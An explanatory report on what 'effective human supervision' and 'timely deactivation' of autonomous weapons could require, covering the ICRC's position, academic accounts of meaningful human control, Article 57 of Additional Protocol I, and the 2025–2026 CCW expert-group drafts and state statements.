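# Effective human supervision and timely deactivation of autonomous weapons: what the standard could require

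## What autonomous weapons are and where the two requirements come from

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without anyone intervening in those steps. The definition covers weapons of any shape and level of sophistication. After someone launches the weapon or switches it on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions, and it fires when the readings match a stored description called a "target profile". The user knows roughly what kind of thing the weapon should hit, but not which one it will hit, or exactly where and when.

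The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation at the origin of the Geneva Conventions. In the background paper to its position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) describes them as weapons that "fire themselves" and suggests a quick test, which is to ask whether a person chose the specific target. The US Department of Defense makes nearly the same distinction, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. So does the UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), whose *Rolling text* (2025) has a working description of systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening.

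A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon by the ICRC's test, though it may contain no computer. Armed forces also have more elaborate autonomous weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, "active protection" launchers that defend tanks in the same way, and drones that attack radars. One such drone, the Israeli Harpy, could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself as early as the 1990s, according to Just Security.

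According to the ICRC, proponents claim that autonomous weapons react faster than people, close off an area without constant watch, keep attacking when jamming cuts the radio link, and let a few soldiers field many weapons. Much of the difficulty of supervision comes from these same advantages, because each reduces the supervisor's time, attention or connection to the weapon. Some proponents also claim greater precision. The ICRC replies that autonomy weakens precision, because the user chooses a general type of target rather than a particular one. This argument concerns what the user knows at launch, and the ICRC gives no figures on how often autonomous or other weapons hit the wrong thing.

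### One attack, and where a person can act in it

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition over a stretch of road to destroy enemy tanks. A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead and circles until it finds something to strike. The attack has five steps.

1. Detect: the camera picks up a warm object moving along the road.
2. Identify: the software compares the object with the target profile and finds a match, or not.
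3. Select: among the objects that match, the software commits to one.
4. Engage: the drone dives and the warhead explodes.
5. Assess: someone works out what the strike did and whether another should follow. A drone that destroys itself in its own attack cannot do this, so the task falls to another sensor or to a person with footage, if there is any.

When an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, the error typically occurs at identification and the harm at engagement. The software might mistake a farm vehicle for a tank a second or two before the weapon fires, or much earlier. How much a person can do in that time depends on how human control is arranged.

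| Arrangement | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack ("in the loop") | Between selection and engagement | No attack takes place |
| Watching with power to stop ("on the loop") | From activation until it is too late to stop the attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Setting limits beforehand | Before activation | The attack goes ahead, within the limits |

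If each attack needs approval, a distracted operator or a broken radio link means a missed target, but if a supervisor only watches, either failure lets a wrong attack go ahead.

Strictly, a weapon is not autonomous if a person must approve every attack. Such weapons belong in the comparison because the same hardware can often work in more than one way. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target. Human approval of its attacks therefore depends on procedure as well as design. The ICRC says a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would be enough to let many remote-controlled weapons apply force on their own.

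An operator's approval can also become outdated. The US definitions treat a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the "specific target group" it will attack, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. If they may, the operator's approval has become a limit set beforehand.

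Such operating limits cover the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. In practice, armed forces combine them with supervision. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods, many stay fixed in one place, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can authorise, override, veto or deactivate. Limits make the operator's job easier because there is less to watch and less can change. Whether they can replace the operator is a separate question. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages is no substitute for control during use.

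### Written rules and learned recognition

A warship's close-in weapon system is a radar-directed gun that shoots down missiles moments before they would hit. Engineers wrote the rules it follows, which in simplified form count any object heading towards the ship above a certain speed as a threat. The rules can be wrong, and any aircraft that meets them, including a friendly one, will set off the gun. But an officer can learn the rules, work out which objects would meet them, and switch the gun out of automatic mode when friendly aircraft are near.

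A drone may recognise vehicles with an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "tank" or "lorry" to a picture. Engineers don't write down what a tank looks like, but give the program many labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until it produces the right labels. The classifier may work very well, but nobody can tell from those numbers which objects will trigger an attack, and it can fail on scenes unlike its training pictures. Russia's V2U may be a weapon of this sort. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an autonomous loitering munition, deployed in February 2025, and according to Just Security it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its description calls for some caution.

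The supervisors of the two weapons face different problems. The officer on the ship has to judge whether the fast object on the radar is a missile, usually over open sea. The drone's supervisor has to judge whether the vehicle in the picture is a tank, perhaps on a road that civilians also use, and without a list of what might cause the program to misidentify it.

### What falls outside the definition

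Most military drones are not autonomous weapons. A remote pilot steers the aircraft, picks the target and decides when to fire. Automatic guidance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target after losing the data link, but a person had picked the target and flew the drone until the final dive. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes autonomous navigation and this kind of "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined.

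The ICRC also excludes decision-support software, which analyses data and may recommend targets to a commander. A person still launches the attack with another weapon. How freely that person judges the recommendation matters, but it is a separate issue from stopping a weapon that is already running.

An outsider may find it hard to tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against logistics convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, with no data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strike missions.

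### The law behind the requirements

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. It places duties on people, since a weapon cannot obey or break a law. Three of its principles are relevant to supervision.

Distinction means that armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A target profile based on a lorry's shape would match both a lorry taking soldiers to the front, which may be a lawful target, and an identical lorry full of families fleeing the fighting, which is not.

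Proportionality means that a commander may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a radar on an empty hillside raises no proportionality problem. If three buses of civilians stop beside it, the same strike may be unlawful, even though the radar is still a military target.

Precautions in attack means that attackers must do everything feasible to avoid, or at least reduce, civilian harm, including checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon, and giving warning where circumstances permit. The duty continues after the order is given, so an officer who has ordered a strike on an ammunition store and then learns that the building is now a shelter for civilians must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the strike. This duty is the legal basis for requiring deactivation. Additional Protocol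 I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive, and an attacker who cannot stop the weapon cannot meet that requirement.

The ICRC argues from these principles that, because users do not know which object will trigger a strike, they must judge in advance whether every strike that could occur would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It argues that they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The ICRC also holds that each attack begins when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that views on this differ. If the ICRC is right, the duty to call off an attack applies the whole time the weapon is searching, and there must be some way to notice changes on the ground throughout that time.

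In the ICRC's view, technical features do not fulfil the duty by themselves, and a self-deactivation mechanism does not excuse an army from taking other feasible precautions. Where an army has a choice, the rules on precautions may require it to use a weapon that a person can stop rather than one that works too fast for anyone to intervene.

### The ICRC's position of May 2021

The idea that weapons should become harmless once their users lose control of them dates back at least to 1907, when states agreed on rules of this kind for naval contact mines. The wording now in use took shape in the ICRC's contributions to the UN talks. In a working paper for those talks, the ICRC (2019) drew partly on civilian experience with autonomous systems. It called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", and added that designers must make meaningful and timely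 intervention possible. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* listed deactivation both among the controls on the weapon itself, next to fail-safe mechanisms, and among the controls that work through a human operator.

According to Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the ICRC published its formal position on 12 May 2021, and its president, Peter Maurer, announced it in a speech to diplomats. The organisation had previously left open whether limits should be set by law, policy or shared practice, but it now recommended binding rules in three parts.

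- States should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- They should ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* specifies force against persons directly, as opposed to objects, so the ban would cover a drone that hunts soldiers on foot but not one that attacks a tank with a crew inside.
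- They should restrict all the others through a combination of limits: on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as warships or radars; on duration, area and scale; and on situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians.

The last of these restrictions is a set of requirements for human–machine interaction, in which the ICRC uses the phrase "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

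In the ICRC's scheme, supervision is the last of several safeguards. A supervisor never has to watch a weapon that attacks people, or one whose behaviour nobody can predict, and ideally watches a small area with no civilians in it for a short time. A state could adopt the requirement for "effective" supervision and "timely" deactivation without the other limits, which would make its supervisors' job much harder. This is a real possibility, since in August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still asking states, in a working paper for the UN talks, to add the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature. A News reported that a conference in Geneva in November extended those talks through 2028 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

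Weapons that use machine learning to recognize targets are also hard to fit into this scheme. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. On that reading, the first ban would cover many drones with trained classifiers, and there would be no need to decide how to supervise them. States that do not accept the reading will have to rely on supervision for the weapons whose errors are hardest to foresee.

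The same paper also reworded the requirement so that a user must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, and to intervene and where appropriate deactivate it in a timely manner, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. This fallback is sensible for a weapon that has lost its radio link, but it also allows an army to field a weapon that no one supervises if supervision is not feasible, and the paper sets no test for feasibility in this context.

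The ICRC has not specified how effective supervision must be or how quickly a weapon must be deactivated, so states that want to write these requirements into a rule have to decide both. Effective supervision could mean as little as an officer at a screen with a working switch. It could also mean that the officer's presence makes a wrong attack measurably less likely, which trials would have to show. The natural reference point for "timely" is the last moment when anyone can still stop the attack. For a gun firing at incoming missiles, that moment may come seconds after the first sign of error, while for a drone that circles for an hour it may come much later.

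## What meaningful human control could mean

A rule that requires effective supervision must also specify what people should control. This could be each attack, the weapon, the effects of using it, or the whole process by which an armed force plans and carries out strikes. Lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have debated this choice under the heading of "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons, brought the phrase into use with a 2013 paper on British policy, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper from an American think tank.

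Meaningful human control rests on two convictions, which Roff and Moyes (2016) set out for delegates to the UN talks in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. And a person who presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not in control either. Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon each time but knowing nothing about the target. Everyone in the debate wants more control than this, but they disagree about how much more and who has to provide it.

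### Ten minutes in automatic mode

Suppose a warship off a hostile coast has a close-in gun that fires at anything approaching fast enough. The officer in charge checks the radar, sees no friendly or civilian aircraft nearby, and puts the gun into automatic mode for ten minutes. In the sixth minute, a friendly jet with a broken radio turns towards the ship.

In one version of the story, the officer is still watching the radar and can switch the gun off. In the other, the officer has gone to deal with a fire below deck and nobody is watching. The jet's situation has a precedent. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, as Horowitz and Scharre recall, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

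### Controlling each attack

Article 36's 2013 paper asked for control over individual attacks and listed three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who judge the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. The list does not require anyone to watch the weapon or be able to stop it.

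Much depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepted that a single attack may include several target objects, but thought control would no longer be meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh consideration. If the ten minutes on the ship are one attack, the officer's decision to switch the gun on may cover all of them. The ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation supports this reading. But if the gun shoots down a missile in the first minute and targets the jet in the sixth, it is hard to see the two as one attack.

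Roff and Moyes built on the same approach and arrived at four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. People should act in time and be able to intervene in time. They should also be accountable to a certain standard.

The third element comes closest to a duty to deactivate the weapon, but it does not always require a person to do so. A human must start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still valid. After that, "another system, process, or human" may intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-out that recognised the jet's identification signal could satisfy this element even if no one was supervising the weapon.

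Roff and Moyes are much stricter about authorisation. In their view, a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to, and each attack needs its own human legal judgement. They derive this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They also hold that the judgement must be made at the tactical level, so an admiral's general order would not be enough. They worry that armies will stretch the word "attack" to cover larger areas and longer periods. A commander could then comply with the law on paper while knowing less and less about what the weapon would hit. But they concede that the law does not fix how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be, so their argument does not settle the question of the ten minutes.

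The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts on military robots, went further in 2014. Its minimum standards, which Horowitz and Scharre reproduce, require a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and to be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. The commander must also have enough time to deliberate about the target and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. The unwatched gun does not meet these standards. Even the watched gun may not, because a missile can be seconds away when the gun opens fire, leaving the officer no time to deliberate.

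### Controlling the weapon

Horowitz and Scharre think ICRAC's standard would outlaw much of ordinary warfare, because soldiers have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area at least since the catapult and have never been able to call back a simple projectile after launching it. They add that at least 30 countries own supervised autonomous systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases, and that these have been in use for decades without serious dispute over their legality. They think states will not adopt a definition that rules out such weapons.

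Their own account has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Operators also have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Developers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that people have effective control over its use. An operator may rely on other people's decisions and on machines. For example, they think a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range still exercises meaningful control, even though the pilot knows of the aircraft only through sensors and computers.

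The watched gun passes easily. Horowitz and Scharre write that crews control such guns today through the rules of engagement, the decision to activate, and real-time supervision by someone who can turn the system off. But supervision is not one of their three components, and they argue that a requirement to abort a weapon after launch lacks "feasibility and precedent". The unwatched gun could therefore pass too, if what the officer knew at the start was enough for the whole ten minutes.

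The thrown rock is a poor comparison for a gun in automatic mode. Neither a rock nor a shell can be recalled, but unlike a rock, the gun keeps responding to new objects for ten minutes, and the officer can prevent the next burst by switching it off. The history of projectiles is thus a good argument against a duty to abort every shell in flight, but a weak one against a duty to keep the gun under watch. Using present practice as a yardstick also makes it impossible to tell whether that practice is good enough. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the Patriot shootings as a real example of a weapon hitting the wrong target with no human deemed responsible.

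### Controlling the effects

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed another approach in 2018, with two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition, as *Meaningful human control* (2021) explains it, requires a system made up of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand what the system can do and to be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

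If a jet is friendly, that is a strong reason not to shoot at it, but the gun cannot respond to that reason because it goes only by speed and heading. A watching officer can, so the officer and the gun together satisfy the tracking condition, provided the officer recognises the jet and reaches the switch in time. Once the officer leaves, tracking fails unless engineers have given the gun another way to recognise friendly aircraft. Live supervision is thus one of several ways to achieve tracking. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise concludes that, for intelligent systems in general, tracking does not require direct human action but does require a machine that perceives its surroundings well.

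Tracing can be easier to satisfy than it looks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the idea to scientific research, notes that tracing's two conditions need to hold only for some of the people involved in a system. If the gun's chief engineer understands it thoroughly and accepts responsibility for it, tracing might be satisfied even if the officer at the switch is badly trained. A rule on supervision would have to close this gap, because the engineer is not on the ship when the jet appears.

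*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a work on AI agents, discusses whose reasons count. A system can perfectly follow the reasons closest to the action while failing to follow more distant ones. The gun on the ship hits anything fast, as the officer set it to do, and so defeats the fleet's aim of protecting its own aircraft. The same work discusses an argument that the relevant reasons must be good ones, not just whatever moves the person in charge. An officer who did not care about the jet would not bring the gun under meaningful control simply by being content with what it did. This standard is demanding, and examiners could test it only if they agreed beforehand which aircraft the gun should spare.

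Johannes Himmelreich's notion of "robust tracking control", as defined in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), is easier to turn into a test. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the commander gave it, and would not occur if the commander did not. With a reliable gun, the order to switch to automatic mode gives the officer control over whether incoming missiles are shot down. It may not give the officer control over the safety of friendly aircraft, which depends on whether the sky in the sixth minute still resembles the sky the officer checked at the start. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that commanders can claim this kind of control only while they have good grounds to think their picture of the battlefield is accurate. Those grounds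 weaken quickly in cluttered places and more slowly over open sea.

### Controlling the whole process

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the concept of meaningful human control does not fit the way armed forces work. She gave an example in an earlier post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, as part of research that drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Other people have already identified the compound, estimated the civilian harm, chosen the bombs and approved the strike. The pilot flies to the release area and presses the switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it, without seeing the compound or analysing the law.

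Considered alone, the pilot looks rather like the person with the light bulb, but Ekelhof thinks the important question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, because control is spread over many people at different stages of targeting. On the ship, this would draw attention to whoever wrote the rules for automatic mode, and to the controllers who knew that the jet's radio had failed. This is useful because even the best supervisor may not recognise a jet without being told about it.

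The comparison with the F-16 is limited because nobody, on the ship or ashore, chose the jet the way somebody chose the compound, so the organisation has no earlier decision about it to share out. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise control at the planning stage. This may work for fixed targets known in advance, but not for targets that turn up later. Their example is the Harpy NG, a later model of the radar-hunting Harpy that can search for up to nine hours, during which an enemy could move a radar next to a school.

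Some authors would put most of the control into instructions written in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) asks whether people can control very fast actions at all, and suggests thinking in terms of command, exercised through directives written before deployment. Roff also described control broadly in a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, where she presented the earliest version of the idea as a way to supply processes and rules for permissible use, not as physical control over the weapon. A captain could write such a directive for the gun, limiting it to ten minutes and one sector of the sky. The directive would have saved the jet only if its writer had anticipated a jet with a broken radio.

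Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to arrange these ideas in a usable order. He collected statements from 2013 to 2021 by states, NGOs, international organisations and scholars, and found five common elements, which he links as a chain. Awareness of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon ("weaponeering") and the limits on its use ("context control"). Awareness and context control allow commanders to predict what will happen, and together these elements lead to accountability.

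Applied to the ship, the chain gives a list of questions. Did the officer know what would make the gun fire and what was flying nearby? Was an automatic gun the right choice? Were ten minutes and this stretch of sea tight enough limits? Could the officer foresee what the gun might hit in the sixth minute? If not, the chain shows where to look for the fault. Kwik also names ways awareness breaks down, including poor training, misplaced trust in the machine and too little knowledge of the surroundings. But live supervision is not one of his five elements. His method favours points of agreement and gives every statement equal weight, so it is better for finding what the accounts share than for deciding whether someone must stay at the console.

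### Different control for different uses

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, identify three purposes of human control. People should act as a fail-safe against breaches of the law, people should bear responsibility, and moral agents rather than machines should make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. How much control this takes depends on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, so they give up on finding one formula for every weapon. Adapting a scale by the robotics scholar Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels of control. At level 1 a person selects the target and starts the attack, and at level 2 a person chooses among targets that a program suggests. At level 3 a person approves each attack, at level 4 a person watches and can stop the attack, and at level 5 the only human control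 is the limits set before activation.

The default is level 1 or 2. States may agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, but level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini name the Phalanx, an American gun like the one in the example, as a weapon for which level 4 might be acceptable. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, favour levels 1 and 2. A drone with a trained image classifier would therefore normally need a person to choose its targets, not just watch it.

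Their proposal leaves the watched gun at level 4 and moves the unwatched gun to level 5. The 2021 version makes a narrow exception for limits so tight that people can reliably trace each targeting decision back to a human. It also confines level 4 to weapons that defend only against objects. If the gun's rules also cover crewed aircraft, it may need level 3, where someone approves each shot, but a person may be too slow to do that against a missile.

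British experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that such distinctions can matter to armed forces as well as campaigners. One version searched by itself for targets inside an area the operator had marked out. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, this version was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

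The accounts give these verdicts on the gun:

| Account | Officer watching | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's list of 2013 | Acceptable if the ten minutes are one attack | The same |
| Roff and Moyes | Acceptable if the ten minutes are one attack | Acceptable on the same condition, if another system or process can intervene |
| ICRAC's standards of 2014 | Doubtful, for lack of time to deliberate | Unacceptable |
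| Horowitz and Scharre | Acceptable | Possibly acceptable, if the officer's information stays good enough |
| Tracking and tracing | Acceptable if the officer can recognise and spare the jet | Unacceptable unless the gun can do so |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the wider organisation | Depends on the wider organisation |
| Kwik | Acceptable if the officer can predict the effects | The same |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Acceptable as an agreed exception, if the gun fires only at objects | Unacceptable, unless the limits are extremely tight |

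Only ICRAC and Amoroso and Tamburrini require a live supervisor for this gun, and Amoroso and Tamburrini allow a narrow exception. The others treat live supervision as one means among several or leave it off their lists. A state whose only standard was "meaningful human control" could therefore argue that leaving the console empty was lawful.

### Objections to the idea

This result supports the common complaint that the term hides disagreement. Kwik notes that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and others attribute the term's popularity to its intuitive appeal, despite its lack of clarity. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024) still found it relatively indeterminate. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* also questions whether the usual elements amount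 to a distinct standard. For example, the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects.

When critics called "meaningful human control" vague, Article 36 (2016) replied that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure debate. Roff and Moyes likewise regard the word "meaningful" as a sign that states still have to define the control they want. To those who think existing law is enough, they answer that the law depends on terms such as "attack", which armies can stretch. These are good defences of the phrase as a topic for negotiation, but a treaty would still need to define it, because otherwise two states could sign the same text and disagree about the empty console. Some proposals give drafters factors to work with. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, suggests judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. The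 gun does well on the first two and badly on discernment.

A different objection is that certifying the machine matters more than watching it. This is plausible for the gun. Navies put such guns into automatic mode because people may be too slow to respond, and a device that reliably recognised friendly aircraft might protect the jet better than a tired officer. But a certificate covers only the gun's behaviour under trial conditions. The officer cannot learn from it whether a jet with a broken radio will cross the ship's path that afternoon. Someone still has to judge whether the gun's rules suit the next ten minutes, and notice when they no longer do. Horowitz and Scharre's account includes both testing and informed decisions, which serve these different purposes.

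The hardest objection to human control is that it could let a person hold back a machine that is more accurate than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that autonomous weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger, though he thought the technical problems were daunting. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine with a better average can still make disastrous mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In adversarial tests, which use inputs chosen to fool a system, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Because people and machines make different mistakes, a person can catch some of the machine's errors even if the person is less accurate overall.

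Whether human supervision is worth having depends on what the supervisor stops by mistake. Suppose a weapon would make 1,000 attacks if left alone, 10 of them on the wrong target. A supervisor stops 6 of those 10, but also 40 of the 990 correct ones. Supervision has cut wrong attacks by more than half. If the weapon is a drone hunting tanks, 40 tanks get away and may be attacked later. If it is a ship's gun defending against missiles, 40 missiles get through. The same supervisor could be well worth having for the drone but a danger to the ship's crew.

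Amoroso and Tamburrini also reply that respect for human dignity requires a person to make the decision to kill, however accurately a machine might make it. This argument has little bearing on a gun that fires at uncrewed missiles. Where people are the targets, it seems to require a person to approve each attack, since a supervisor who merely lets an attack go ahead has not clearly decided that anyone should die.

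## What official texts require and what they leave undefined

None of the accounts of meaningful human control is binding. Whether the officer on the warship may leave the console depends on treaties, the drafts states are negotiating, and armed forces' own orders.

### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, from 1977, is the closest thing to a binding rule on stopping a weapon. Under it, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

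Suppose a loitering munition with orders to hit tanks circles over a road and begins an attack on a combine harvester. The article requires the attack to stop once someone has recognised the harvester, but it does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent, who must then cancel, or how sure anyone has to be. It therefore gives no guidance to a supervisor with a grainy picture who thinks the object is "probably" a tank. If nobody is watching the video, the mistake may never become apparent, and the duty to stop the attack would then never apply.

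Other parts of Article 57 close some of this gap. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and at the UN talks in September 2026 Norway argued that this duty calls for a new assessment when circumstances change. A judgment made before activation may therefore not be enough. The United Kingdom cited the same article for its emphasis on expected effects, which a commander can judge beforehand. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, automatic transcript that is more reliable for the states' positions than for their exact words.

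Article 57(2)(b) sets no time limit and does not require that a weapon be stoppable. Gunners do not breach it when they cannot recall a shell. A state that wants someone to be able to stop the drone between the twelfth and thirteenth minutes needs a more specific rule.

### The draft of December 2025

States have been working on such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, as the Associated Press noted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). From 2024 to 2026 the GGE on LAWS, the convention's expert group, spent 30 days in formal meetings on a "rolling text" proposed by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

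The central sentence of the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS is general: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States "should ensure" this through several measures, but "should" is weaker than the "must" or "shall" of a binding rule. The words "inter alia" ("among other things") before the measures make the list open-ended. Other parts of the draft cover testing, training and bias. Most of the clauses relevant to supervision contain at least one word that nobody could measure without a further definition.

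| What the draft asks for | Words without a threshold | What a tester would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| People can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | "adequately" | How many minutes, square kilometres and attacks |
| The weapon cannot change its mission parameters without a person | "significantly" | Whether, for example, a search area one kilometre wider counts |
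| People can deactivate the weapon, and/or it has a self-destruct or similar mechanism | "in a timely manner" | How many seconds, counted from which event |
| The weapon stays within a perimeter and attacks only military objects | "defined", "minimize" | How large the perimeter may be, and how much risk may remain |
| States test the weapon, including in simulations | "realistic" | Which conditions, and how many trials |
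| States prevent and mitigate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | "as much as possible" | How many wrong targets a supervisor may let through |

The word "supervision" does not appear in the draft. The ICRC's phrase covers both effective supervision and timely deactivation, but the draft has a counterpart only for timely deactivation. Under the draft, states should train operators and give them understandable interfaces, but no clause requires an operator to watch the weapon after activation.

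The deactivation clause also does not require that a person be able to stop the weapon. States should ensure that deactivation is possible "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", the drone over the road could have a radio link through which a supervisor can stop it, a timer that disables the warhead, or both. With only the timer, nobody could stop the drone once it was in the air.

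"Timely" appears in the first half of the clause and does not clearly apply to the timer. An army could claim that a drone met the clause because it had a self-deactivation mechanism that disabled it after six hours, even though it had hit the harvester in the twelfth minute. A timer limits how long a faulty weapon stays dangerous, but it does not prevent the first wrong strike unless something else triggers the shutdown. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would rule out weapons that have only a timer, but also weapons designed without a radio link. To allow weapons without a link, a drafter could require a timer on every weapon and a way for a human to stop the weapon wherever a link exists.

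The clause does not specify who or what deactivates the weapon, so it could be a person, another machine or the weapon itself. As the ICRC pointed out during the September session, the clause also requires only that users be able to deactivate the weapon, not that they do so. The duty to deactivate it still has to come from Article 57.

A reference to the clause by number, such as "36(d)", needs a date because the numbering changed between drafts. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a rolling text from June 2026, draft reports dated 7 July and 3 September, and additional suggestions from the Chair. The control measures were in section III, paragraph 7 in December, paragraph 36 in July, paragraph 38 of the Chair's suggestions, paragraph 37 of the 3 September draft, and paragraph 36 again by the last day. Subparagraph (d) covered deactivation in the Chair's suggestions but changes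 to mission parameters on the last day.

### How long control has to last

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The Chair had proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that it will comply with IHL. Norway objected that this made a decision before activation sound sufficient. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making this determination in good faith, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. For example, an officer could take great care before activating a weapon that nobody can deactivate.

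Ireland proposed adding that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the time or mental capacity to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, although the weapon's own software might still be able to.

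Israel objected more broadly to the phrase "human judgment and control". It wanted the two terms separated because together they suggest continuing control while the weapon operates. Israel holds that people can exercise judgment without continuous supervision, through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Türkiye took a similar position on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, it stated for the record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Sri Lanka, by contrast, argued that the word "indirectly" creates a loophole that could let machines attack without real-time supervision.

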